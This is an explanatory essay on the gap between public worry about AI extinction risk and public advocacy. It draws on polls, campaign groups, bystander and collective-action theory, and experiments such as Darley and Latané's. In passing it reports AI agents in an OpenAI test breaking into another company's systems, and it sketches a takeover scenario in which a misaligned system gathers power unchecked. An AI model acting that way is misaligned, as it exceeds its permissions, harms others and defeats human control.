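# Why people who worry about AI risk hesitate to speak out: responsibility, fear of looking foolish, and the sense of lacking standing

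## The gap between worry about AI and public action

Many people say that artificial intelligence (AI) worries them, but few act on that worry in public. This difference is the concern-action gap. At the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Counts of public action are far smaller. The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at every mental task. In April 2026, its *Mail your Congress Members* page invited Americans to join "over 15,000 people" who had already contacted their representatives. This is the group's own count and leaves out everyone who wrote without its help, but it would take an enormous number of uncounted letters to bring the two figures close together.

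An invented but ordinary case helps separate the possible reasons. Dana keeps the books for a building firm in Ohio. She has read that some of the scientists who built modern AI think it could kill everyone. In the summer of 2026, she followed the news that AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into another company's systems. She is worried and opens her representative's contact form, but she closes it without sending a message.

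Dana may see her own letter as optional because she expects scientists, campaign groups or others in her district to write. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, where a person feels less obliged to act because many others could. She could also feel too much responsibility. If she takes the warnings at face value, everyone she loves is in danger and no letter is remotely enough, and a duty that large can leave her doing nothing.

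A person who worries about AI may also hesitate because she thinks she will look foolish. This is called evaluation apprehension, the fear that onlookers will judge her silly, alarmist or incompetent. It can persist even after she decides to act. At a march in London in November 2026, a protester who gave his name only as Chris was among hundreds of people who agreed with him, yet he began his case to a reporter with "I know it sounds very crazy and very science fiction", according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

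Or Dana may think, "Who am I to say?" Psychological standing is a person's sense of being entitled to speak or act on an issue because she has a stake in it, knows about it or holds a moral conviction about it. It is separate from skill, so Dana may write excellent letters for a living and still feel that she isn't entitled to write about AI.

It is useful to distinguish the obstacles because they respond to different remedies. Suppose a staffer told Dana that nobody in the district had ever written about AI. She could no longer rely on others to write, so her sense of responsibility should grow, but her fear of seeming odd might grow too. An anonymous petition would spare her the embarrassment but would not reduce her doubt about whether she has the standing to sign it.

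### What people mean by AI risk

Some harms from AI have already happened. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system misidentified him, and Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI-written scripts and digital doubles. Waging Nonviolence's June 2025 analysis, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, describes both cases. People also expect future harms. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which majorities saw a high risk of hacking, lost jobs, wider inequality and people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, while a third saw a high risk of human extinction. Extinction is one kind of existential risk, which also includes humanity permanently and drastically losing its prospects. The argument for this risk is roughly that developers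 build a system smarter than any person, its goals differ from the ones they intended, it gathers power to pursue those goals, and nobody can stop it.

What holds Dana back probably depends on which of these she has in mind. A scriptwriter who fears for her job has an obvious stake and can raise the issue through her union. Extinction threatens everyone alike, so no one in particular has to speak up about it or has a special claim to do so. People may also fear looking foolish if they raise it, because it sounds like the plot of a film.

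### What advocacy asks of people

Advocacy here means any public attempt to influence decisions about AI, from talking to acquaintances or signing a petition to lobbying and protest. BlueDot, an organisation that trains people for work on AI safety, adopted a similarly broad definition in 2025 after talking to about 30 people in the field, mainly in the UK. It counts public education and written policy recommendations as advocacy, and notes that some people dislike the word itself. These people may still be willing to explain AI risk to a colleague.

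Campaign groups publish their own estimates of the time involved. PauseAI, an international protest and lobbying group that wants a halt to the training of the most powerful systems, sorts its suggestions by whether a volunteer has five minutes, an hour, five hours or five days a week. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* has online tools for reaching lawmakers, and PauseAI's *US lobby guide* has a sample agenda for a meeting with a politician's staff. A personal website, *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, points Germans to a service where anyone can put a public question to a member of parliament. The main options look like this for someone in Dana's position:

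| Form of advocacy | Time | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to friends or colleagues | Minutes | People she will meet again tomorrow |
| Sharing a post | 5 minutes, by PauseAI's estimate | Everyone who follows her |
| Emailing, mailing or calling a lawmaker with a ready-made tool | 1–3 minutes, by ControlAI's estimate | Office staff |
| Asking a member of parliament a public question | Depends on whether she writes her own | Anyone online, along with the reply |
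| Writing a letter or handing out flyers | An hour, by PauseAI's estimate | One office, or a street of strangers |
| Meeting a politician or the politician's staff | About 30 minutes in the room; PauseAI lists it under 5 hours | People across a table, who will hear a personal story |
| Joining a protest | 5 hours, by PauseAI's estimate | Passers-by, colleagues who see the news, cameras |

Very few people go further, for example by holding a hunger strike outside a company's offices or risking arrest by blocking its doors.

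An action can take little time and still expose someone to judgment. Raising extinction over lunch is quicker than almost anything else in the table, but it exposes Dana to the people whose opinion of her matters most. Sending the ready-made email takes about as long, and almost nobody will know she did it. If she sends the email but avoids the lunch conversation, embarrassment is a likely reason. If she does neither, lack of time is a weak explanation, since both are quick.

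That last inference relies on estimates from groups that want recruits, and those estimates describe the quick version of each task. In a comment under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a director of PauseAI Australia who works in IT automation recalls spending about six hours on a first email to a politician, and still feels "unsuited, both temperamentally and skill-wise" to the work. At the volunteer's first meeting, the politician's staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, which seemed implausible given how badly AI was polling. The volunteer later concluded that "concern != outreach". This is one person's memory, and that person did write, so it cannot explain why others never have.

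### Reasons for silence that are not obstacles of this kind

Dana might have closed the tab for reasons unrelated to responsibility, embarrassment or standing. The simplest is a lack of information. The 2026 polls suggest that most Americans have heard AI might be dangerous, but many people who know about the danger may not know that a three-minute email tool exists, or what to ask for when they use it.

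Disbelief is another reason people don't act. Someone who expects AI to take a great many jobs can truthfully say that AI worries her, yet ignore every campaign about extinction because she thinks the argument is nonsense. Others may worry about AI but worry more about the rent, in which case there is no barrier to remove. BlueDot points to YouGov polling in which most Britons express concern about AI but far fewer call it a priority.

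Some people have deliberately decided against acting, sometimes because they take the risk seriously. Transformer's late-2025 report *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives two examples. The writer Anton Leicht expects a mass movement to fall for simplistic messages, push unworkable proposals and tie careful organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety in 2021, thinks an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the problem, citing the dispute over how much water data centres use.

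A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* relays a more elaborate objection from a group chat, that a campaign could build political will only for more skilled political actors to take it over and use it for their own ends. The commenter cites the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the public from the railways but which the railways may have ended up using to suppress competition. Similarly, AI companies could set up a sham self-regulating body, get it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed, and stop everyone's research but their own. The commenter does not think this danger outweighs the benefit of campaigning. Others reply that the argument never compares regulation captured by companies with no regulation at all. The dispute depends on that comparison, and reasonable people could judge it either way and decide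 not to campaign as a result.

People can find it hard to tell these categories apart even in their own case. In the same discussion, a technical researcher apologises for suggesting improvements to PauseAI's work in the UK without helping, and explains, "My excuse is that I do not mix well with the neurotypicals". The researcher calls this an excuse, and it could reflect either a sensible division of labour or a feeling of being the wrong person to speak.

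Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, explains the gap with little reference to individual psychology. In an article for Waging Nonviolence, it argues that movements need shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, money and networks, and a political system open to change. On this account, Dana is silent because nobody organised anything in her town or asked her to take part. The article's claim that people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it is now out of date, but its general point still holds, so silence alone does not prove that a psychological barrier exists.

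### How the question arose

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers kept the statement short because "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the gravest risks, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), which suggests they believed that even experts were holding back.

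Small protest groups followed. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht that same month, and Stop AI formed in California in 2024. They stayed small for some time. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter's largest protest had at one point drawn fewer than 50 people. Most people who worried about AI professionally preferred to work in AI companies, government or think tanks, which Transformer calls the inside game. By late 2025 researchers were asking why the warnings had not moved the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that the warnings had raised public interest in regulation, and attributes this partly to people's habit of avoiding reminders of death.

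The debate about AI became much louder in 2026. After the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, company leaders themselves called for a slower pace, while President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". By October, an AP-NORC survey had found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Irreplaceable, a new group whose founders include climate activists and union leaders, held walkouts across 50 US cities and campuses on 20 October. Only about two dozen people came to the one described in KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). In November another group, Stop The AI Race, announced rallies in about 20 cities around the world, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*.

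### PauseAI's account of the problem

*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by the campaign group PauseAI, explains the gap by describing the subject as hard to bring up, believe, understand and act on.

AI risk is hard to bring up because people laugh, which discourages others from speaking. Professionals fear for their reputations. The AI researcher Jeff Clune recalls that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Opponents call people who worry a cult or part of the industry's hype. The subject is also technical, so politicians who might get a detail wrong have good reason to avoid it.

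People find AI risk hard to believe partly because of normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that life will carry on as usual even during a disaster, and partly because so many doomsday predictions have failed. Pride is a further obstacle for AI researchers. Bengio says it is very hard for the ego to accept that decades of one's own work might be dangerous. Jargon makes the risk harder to understand, as does the feeling that an easy fix, such as a stop button, must exist. PauseAI lists several reasons people struggle to act: they have no instinctive fear of software, they fail to take in very large death tolls, they fear losing social status, and the pressure to do something can itself paralyse them. People also feel that the problem is too big for them to affect, since they are neither AI experts nor lobbyists.

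Most of Dana's possible thoughts are in there. Oddly, "someone else will do it" appears only in a list of comforting beliefs, as the belief that smart people in charge will make sure everything is okay.

All of this comes from a campaigner, and it should not count as evidence for the obstacles it describes. The writer assumes the danger is real and attributes all doubt to denial or discomfort, overlooking people who followed the arguments and disagreed. The facts about behaviour in disasters come from tornadoes and the evacuation of the World Trade Center. The text also treats May 2023 as recent, and its claim that most people instantly dismiss the idea is hard to reconcile with the polls of 2026.

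### What would count as evidence

The ideal study would recruit people who worry about AI but have done nothing, remove one obstacle at a time for some of them at random, and count how many then wrote to a representative. Laboratory experiments on bystanders, embarrassment and standing use random assignment, but they concern emergencies and issues other than AI. Research on climate change is more comparable because that danger is also shared and hard to picture, but its findings still come from a different issue.

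The direct evidence about AI is more limited. Surveys measure how many people worry, but are less reliable on why those people stay quiet, since respondents may not know their reasons or may prefer to give flattering ones. Randomised tests of messages about AI can show a message's effects, though a stated intention to act is a poor substitute for a behavioural outcome, such as signing a real petition. Researchers, company employees and volunteers have described their own hesitation, mostly after overcoming it. Campaign groups have records of real emails, meetings and marches, but these leave out people who never took part.

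## Theories of why concerned people do nothing

Psychologists, economists and sociologists have tried to explain why people who want something done don't do it themselves. They built the main theories around emergencies, shared goods, riots and protests by disadvantaged groups, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork. The theories also conflict on whether telling Dana that thousands of others have already written would make her more likely to write, a question that matters a great deal to campaigners.

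### Five steps from noticing to acting

The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley began studying bystanders after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The New York Times wrongly reported that 38 neighbours had watched and done nothing. According to a reader's comment on an LSE Business Review post about bystanders and climate change, the newspaper later admitted that nobody had seen the whole attack and that two people had called the police. The research that followed has held up better. It found that people are less likely to help when others are present, and *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) describes this bystander effect as robust but not universal.

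In 1970 Latané and Darley proposed that a bystander has to get through five steps before she helps: notice that something is happening, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, know what to do, and do it. If she fails at any step, she doesn't help, according to a blog summary of the model, *Bystander effect* (2022).

Dana has already noticed. Many people haven't, since AI progress mostly reaches them as a slightly better chatbot.

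Interpreting it as an emergency is harder. Experts disagree, so Dana looks to her colleagues for cues. They are cheerfully using AI to draft invoices, and she concludes that they aren't worried. They may be concluding the same about her, because she uses it too. This is how pluralistic ignorance arises, where most people privately hold a view and wrongly believe that most others don't.

Diffusion of responsibility stops people at the third step. Modesty can contribute, when someone expects others to do the job better. In *Beat the bystander effect with minimal social pressure*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimates that hundreds of people have decided against researching existential risk from AI for this reason. He bases the figure on more than a dozen people who told him this, so it is a guess about researchers and only weak evidence of how many voters think this way.

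At the fourth step, Dana needs to know what to ask her representative for and to believe she can ask competently, a belief psychologists call self-efficacy. At the fifth step, she has to send the message, and the fear of looking foolish can still stop her.

Two of the obstacles fit this scheme poorly. Latané and Darley treat responsibility as something a bystander either takes or doesn't, so their scheme doesn't account for feeling too much of it. If the duty overwhelms Dana, she passes the third step easily and then gets stuck at the fourth. Doubts about standing are also hard to place. Anyone may shout "fire", so a bystander in an emergency rarely wonders whether she is entitled to speak. Dana wonders this even though she accepts that someone like her should write and knows how to write a letter.

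It is also unclear how strongly the bystander effect applies to AI. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* reports that the effect is most common in situations that are ambiguous and not physically dangerous, and that it shrinks or reverses when the danger is clear and witnesses can help. This suggests that people are mainly avoiding social risk. AI risk is ambiguous, and few people feel competent to help. The claimed danger is enormous, but Dana faces no physical threat tonight whether she writes or not. On balance, her situation seems closer to those in which people stand by.

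In the LSE post, a psychologist at Delft University of Technology draws a similar analogy with climate change. She argues that people divide their responsibility among 7.7 billion others, fear that their neighbours will laugh if they buy a heat pump and the danger proves a false alarm, and take comfort from everyone else's calm. She offers no new data. One reader replied that the real cause was the billions of dollars spent on persuading people that there was no problem. The same could be true of AI, and Dana would have trouble telling whether the doubts she heard came from such a campaign.

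In *On bystander effects regarding AI risk*, Schubert (2022) notes that people have cited the bystander effect to explain why society doesn't invest more in reducing the risks of advanced AI, and asks how much we should worry about it. One reason to be cautious about applying the effect to AI is that the laboratory result compares the same emergency with more or fewer witnesses, and there is no version of AI risk with a single witness. Bystanders in a laboratory also have minutes to decide, while people who worry about AI have years to talk to each other, form groups and pay specialists. Leaving a fire to the fire brigade is sensible if there is one, so whether Dana is wrong to leave AI to others depends partly on whether those others exist and are any good.

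### The volunteer's dilemma

Economists explain inaction without assuming that people are confused or embarrassed. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of a broken traffic light on a busy road. One phone call would fix it for everyone, but each driver would rather somebody else made the call.

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this as a game and explicitly linked it to Latané and Darley's work on diffusion of responsibility. N people decide at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone gets a benefit b, but each volunteer loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything.

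Suppose everyone abstains with the same probability, q. Volunteering gives you b − c for certain. Abstaining gives you b unless all N − 1 others abstain too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). In equilibrium the two options must be equally good, because if one were better everybody would choose it, and it would then stop being better. So:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

Rearranging, each person abstains with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). Nobody acts at all with probability q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If volunteering costs a fifth of the benefit, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are:

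| People | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts | Average number of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 10 | about 0.16 | about 0.17 | 1.6 |
| 100 | about 0.016 | about 0.20 | 1.6 |

As a group grows, each person becomes much less likely to act, and the chance that no one acts rises slightly. The average number of volunteers barely changes. If the drawbacks and benefits of acting stayed the same, a country of 300 million people would also average fewer than two volunteers.

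People in large groups volunteer far more often than the theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the volunteer's dilemma once for real money, with a benefit of €10 and a cost of either €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly as the theory predicts. In a group of about 100, the theory predicts less than 1%, but 21% volunteered. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. The study had only one group of about 100 at each cost, but the gap is still hard to dismiss because each group included so many individual decisions.

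*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that players in larger groups volunteered less often, as predicted. However, Kopányi-Peuker notes in a review of the experiment that the larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, which is the opposite of what the formula implies.

One explanation is that some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues put people in groups of two to eight and gave all but one member of each group $10. Anyone with the money could offer to give up a little of it to help the member left out, and only the first volunteer paid. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible instant, depending on the cost and on whether the experimenters named the donor afterwards. The researchers call these people "let-me-do-it" types, as distinct from those who help only as a last resort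 and those who would rather leave the deed undone. This eager minority could explain why people write Wikipedia articles and donate blood.

Unlike reporting a broken traffic light, advocacy takes more than one letter. Dana's representative probably won't change position on AI after hearing from one bookkeeper. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that eager volunteers can overcome free riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to provide it, "unless widespread participation is needed". Most of what AI campaigners want does need widespread participation.

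Evidence on games that require several volunteers is limited. Kopányi-Peuker describes a 1993 study by Murnighan and colleagues in which more people said they would volunteer when the group needed more volunteers. This is encouraging for campaigners, but the scenarios were hypothetical and involved no real money.

### When one letter is not enough

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups are bad at obtaining things that benefit all their members. Bergstrom and colleagues quote his conclusion that the larger the group, the further it falls short of the best amount of a shared good. A good AI law would protect Dana whether or not she wrote to Congress. Her letter is very unlikely to decide whether it passes, so a purely self-interested Dana wouldn't spend three minutes writing one. Olson thought large groups overcame this problem mainly through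 coercion or through benefits that only members receive, such as a union's insurance scheme.

Olson's argument probably doesn't strictly apply to Dana, because she cares about other people, and a tiny chance of helping hundreds of millions of them could easily justify three minutes of typing. It applies more strongly when the action takes five hours, or when she believes her letter has no chance of mattering.

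The chance that Dana's letter changes the outcome depends on how many other people write. Suppose a district has 1,000 worried people and the representative will take up the issue if 50 of them write, though real offices are vaguer about what moves them. Dana's letter changes the outcome only if exactly 49 others write. If each of the others has a 1% chance of writing, about ten letters will arrive, and hers will almost certainly not be enough. If each has a 10% chance, about 100 will arrive, and hers will almost certainly not be needed. If each has about a 5% chance, her letter has about a 6% chance of changing the outcome. Dana can therefore decide not to write either because she expects too few letters from others or because she expects enough without hers.

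### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a different model in 1978. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will join in. His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

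If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator breaks a window and nobody follows, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting. The change raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but it prevents the riot.

A small turnout is therefore weak evidence of what people think. The thousands who stayed away from the small Irreplaceable rally outside OpenAI's offices might have been indifferent, or many of them might have been willing to come to a rally of 50. A survey might show which is true, but Granovetter's arithmetic can't. It also doesn't justify assuming that one more recruit would always start a mass movement. Most distributions of thresholds don't produce a chain reaction, and the sequence from 0 to 99 is a deliberately extreme case.

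The model also depends on people seeing one another act. Bystanders can see someone break a window, but emails to a representative are private, so 15,000 could arrive without making anyone else less hesitant. Campaigners can make such actions visible by publishing a running total. They can also ask for conditional commitments, such as a pledge to march only if enough others pledge too, so that no one has to act first.

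### The fire-alarm argument

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky that applied the psychology of bystanders to AI. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. He was mainly addressing people who planned to wait until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was clearly close before starting work on AI safety.

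In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky starts from the laboratory finding that people who see smoke usually report it when alone but often sit still in groups. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out when a fire alarm rings, even though most alarms are false and smoke is better evidence of fire. He argues that the alarm gets them to leave by creating common knowledge, rather than by giving them better evidence. Everyone knows there may be a fire, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. People can then leave without looking like cowards. On this view, people who say they are too uncertain to act are often misreading their own feelings and actually fear embarrassment.

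He then argues that AGI will never have such an alarm. Even the people closest to a technology often can't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Impressive results are also easy to explain away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. He concludes that there will always be warning signs but they will always be open to dispute, so anyone who waits for permission to worry will wait until it is too late.

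Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine believing that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and then to imagine that everyone else believes this too and agrees on the right response. If acting then feels much easier, he argues, their hesitation wasn't really about the forecast. This test isn't conclusive, because other people's agreement is also evidence and makes a joint effort more likely to succeed, so even someone with no fear of embarrassment could reasonably find it easier to act.

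Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, accepts that shame dampens people's response to danger but disputes the rest of the argument. She points out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. If alarms sometimes fail to make leaving socially acceptable, people can't be sure that this one has, so the supposed common knowledge never forms. Some of her evidence is a collection of tweets about ignored alarms, which can't show how common the problem is. She suggests that an alarm may help more modestly, by giving nervous people something to point to besides their own judgment.

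Grace also thinks that societies usually recognize dangers gradually. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few brave people put up with the embarrassment early, which makes it easier for the next ones. Being watched slows this process but doesn't stop it.

Events since then favour Grace on this point. Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep dismissing fears of extinction until the end, but Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement in 2023. Public concern also became widespread without any single event that made it acceptable to worry. Still, Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain open to dispute, and most people can be worried without knowing that the others are.

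A dramatic accident might serve as an alarm. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that such shocks work by showing people the significance of facts they already know. It cites the Soviet satellite Sputnik, after which the budget of America's National Science Foundation tripled by 1959. Others expect little public reaction. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* quotes an imagined future in which an AI model hacks a large computing cluster and the story drops out of the news within days. Schubert found that implausible and expected a stronger reaction. People argued for months after the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, which supports his view, but they did not reach the agreement that a fire alarm is supposed to create.

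### Injustice, efficacy and identity

In 2008 the psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 results from earlier studies of collective action, and found that people were more likely to act if they felt their group was suffering an injustice, especially if they were angry about it. People were also more likely to act if they believed the group could succeed (collective efficacy) and if they identified with it. Identity also had an indirect effect, because people who identified strongly with a group were more inclined to see injustice and to expect success.

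The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 fit this model well. They had a union, an opponent to negotiate with and a contract to win. Dana has none of these. She belongs to no obvious disadvantaged group, and "humanity" is a large and rather vague group to identify with. Campaigners can present the issue as an injustice by saying that a few companies are gambling with everyone's lives without asking. It is unclear whether people worried about extinction respond to that as strikers respond to a pay cut, because the studies mostly concerned groups with more familiar grievances.

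### What the theories imply for messages

Each theory suggests a different message to send Dana. The theories also predict different results if a campaign told her that thousands of people had already written to Congress.

| Theory | What a message should do | Predicted effect of "thousands have already written" |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps | Make the danger clear, ask her personally and give her one specific task | Mixed: the danger looks more real, but the task looks less like hers |
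| Volunteer's dilemma | Reduce the cost and stress that nobody else may do it | She is less likely to write |
| Olson | Offer something that only participants receive | Little or none, since she benefits anyway |
| Thresholds | Make other people's participation visible | She is more likely to write if the number exceeds her threshold |
| Fire-alarm argument | Show that worried people know about each other's worry | She is more likely to write, because it is less embarrassing |
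| Injustice, efficacy and identity | Name the unfairness, show that the group can win and invite her to join it | She is more likely to write, because success seems possible |

The conflict over numbers partly disappears once it is clear how many letters a campaign needs. Hearing about thousands of others should encourage Dana if she thinks the effort is hopeless, but it gives her an excuse not to write if she thinks it is nearly won. Most AI campaigns look much closer to hopeless than to nearly won, so on theory alone, mentioning the crowd is probably better. A campaign could also try to encourage her without giving her an excuse by telling her that thousands have written across the country but hardly anyone in her district has, if that is true.

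*Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, passes on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice that someone who needs help in a crowd should point at one person and ask. An email that says "you" to 100,000 people doesn't single anyone out, and the recipients know it. A request from a friend comes closer, but if the friend also says that the fate of the world is at stake, Dana may go from feeling too little responsibility to feeling too much.

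Publicity could also make people either more or less willing to act. When Bergstrom and colleagues told people that they would name the donors, the share of eager volunteers rose from 22% to 36% where helping cost $1, but only from 15% to 19% where it cost $4. But the participants all agreed that giving money to the unlucky player was kind. Someone who fears that her neighbours will think she is a crank may be put off by having her name published.

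Campaigners might try explaining the bystander effect itself. *Bystander Apathy* claims that people who learn about it become more likely to help, perhaps because the remedy is so obvious. It also raises the question of what happens when everyone in a crowd has learned about the effect. Each person could then reasonably assume that someone else would act on the lesson.

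## Laboratory experiments on responsibility, embarrassment and standing

None of these experiments concerns AI. Their participants overheard a seizure, sat in a room filling with smoke, thought about mentioning climate change to classmates, or considered campaigning on an issue that affected only the opposite sex. Such experiments can show that an obstacle is real and give a rough idea of its size. Applying the findings to Dana's unsent message requires the least extrapolation for embarrassment, because researchers have studied it using climate change.

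### A seizure over the intercom

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) invited 72 New York University students to discuss the personal problems of college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a small room, supposedly to spare everyone embarrassment. The other voices were recordings. In one, a young man hesitantly admitted that he was prone to seizures, particularly around exams. On his next turn he began to stammer, begged for help, said he was going to die, and went quiet.

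The experimenters varied how many other people each student believed were listening. Only one microphone worked at a time, so she couldn't consult the others or hear whether anyone had gone for help. They timed how long she took to leave her room and tell an assistant down the hall, stopping after six minutes.

| Bystanders, including the participant | Participants | Reported the fit before it ended | Average response time | Chance that at least one bystander reports it before it ends |
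|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from Darley and Latané. If each of n bystanders has a probability P of helping, and they decide independently, at least one helps with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n. For five bystanders that is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%.

Each student was much less likely to act when she thought others could, yet the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the fit hardly changed, though the help came later. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a lone bystander would have had about an even chance of having helped, while nobody in a group of five would have moved. The volunteer's dilemma similarly predicts that individuals will hold back while the chance that someone in the group acts stays roughly steady. This is reassuring only where one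 helper is enough, which is rarely true of advocacy.

The groups were small (the 31% is four people out of 13), so the exact percentages deserve little weight, although the overall difference between the groups was unlikely to be due to chance.

Students who had believed that others were listening said afterwards that they had been aware of them but that this had not affected what they did. The comparison between groups suggests that it had, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people why they keep quiet about AI.

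The students who never left their rooms weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands and sweaty palms, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Personality tests didn't predict who would help. Of the 16 individual differences the researchers examined, only the size of the community where students grew up was detectably related to how quickly they helped, and one weak result out of 16 could easily be a fluke.

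Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still torn between guilt at doing nothing and fear of making fools of themselves by overreacting, and had never decided against helping. On this reading, diffusion of responsibility and embarrassment work together, because the presence of others makes doing nothing feel less bad, and the fear of looking foolish can then be enough to stop someone from acting. The experiment didn't measure this directly. When the students went through a checklist of thoughts, they most often ticked that they didn't know exactly what was happening (26 of 65), that it must be a fake (20) and that they didn't know what to do (18).

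### Smoke under observation

Latané and Darley also ran an experiment in 1968 in which people could see one another, unlike the students on the intercom. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, participants filled in a questionnaire, alone or in threes, while the experimenters let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror.

Three-quarters of participants who were alone reported the smoke. When three ordinary participants sat together, somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups, according to CNM. Of the participants who each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it, according to *Bystander Apathy*.

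If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and decided independently, at least one would report it in 98% of groups. The actual figure was 38%. The groups therefore did worse than one person alone, whereas the intercom groups did not by the time the fit ended. Eight groups is a very small sample, but pluralistic ignorance, in which each person mistakes the others' outward calm for a lack of concern, would produce this pattern.

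Of all the bystander experiments, this one most resembles the situation with AI, because a fire would have hurt the bystanders themselves. They still sat there, so a personal stake in a danger evidently doesn't guarantee that people will speak up about it.

Commenters under *Bystander Apathy* raise a fair objection to the 10% figure. If two people carry on writing while the room fills with smoke, a newcomer might reasonably conclude that they know what it is. The participants also knew they were in a psychology experiment, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who suspects a trick. Dana can likewise ask whether her colleagues know something she doesn't. Their calm would be good evidence if they had looked into the dangers of AI and found nothing to worry about, but most probably know no more about them than she does.

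### When company matters less

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from research between the 1960s and 2010, covering more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of other people reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who was alone would be more inclined to help than a randomly chosen person in company about 60% of the time. Many people still help when others are present, and being alone doesn't guarantee that someone will help.

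The effect varied a lot around this average. Other bystanders made less difference when the situation seemed dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when helping carried a physical risk. Fischer and colleagues argue that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and find it more upsetting, which pushes them to act. The effect was also weaker when the other bystanders could offer physical support, for example when they weren't strangers, or when they were ordinary participants rather than actors told to sit still or people present only virtually.

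In an earlier experiment by Fischer, having company made much less difference to whether people helped when the attacker was large. According to the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

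Researchers disagree about how much danger weakens the bystander effect. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites the meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues as proof that the effect doesn't hold in violent emergencies and can even reverse, so that people help more when others are present. Fischer and colleagues' own summary is more cautious, reporting "non-negative" effects in certain dangerous emergencies, which could also mean no effect. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review of research using camera footage, includes a study in which the likelihood of intervention was unrelated to how dangerous the incident was. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that danger itself moves people to act.

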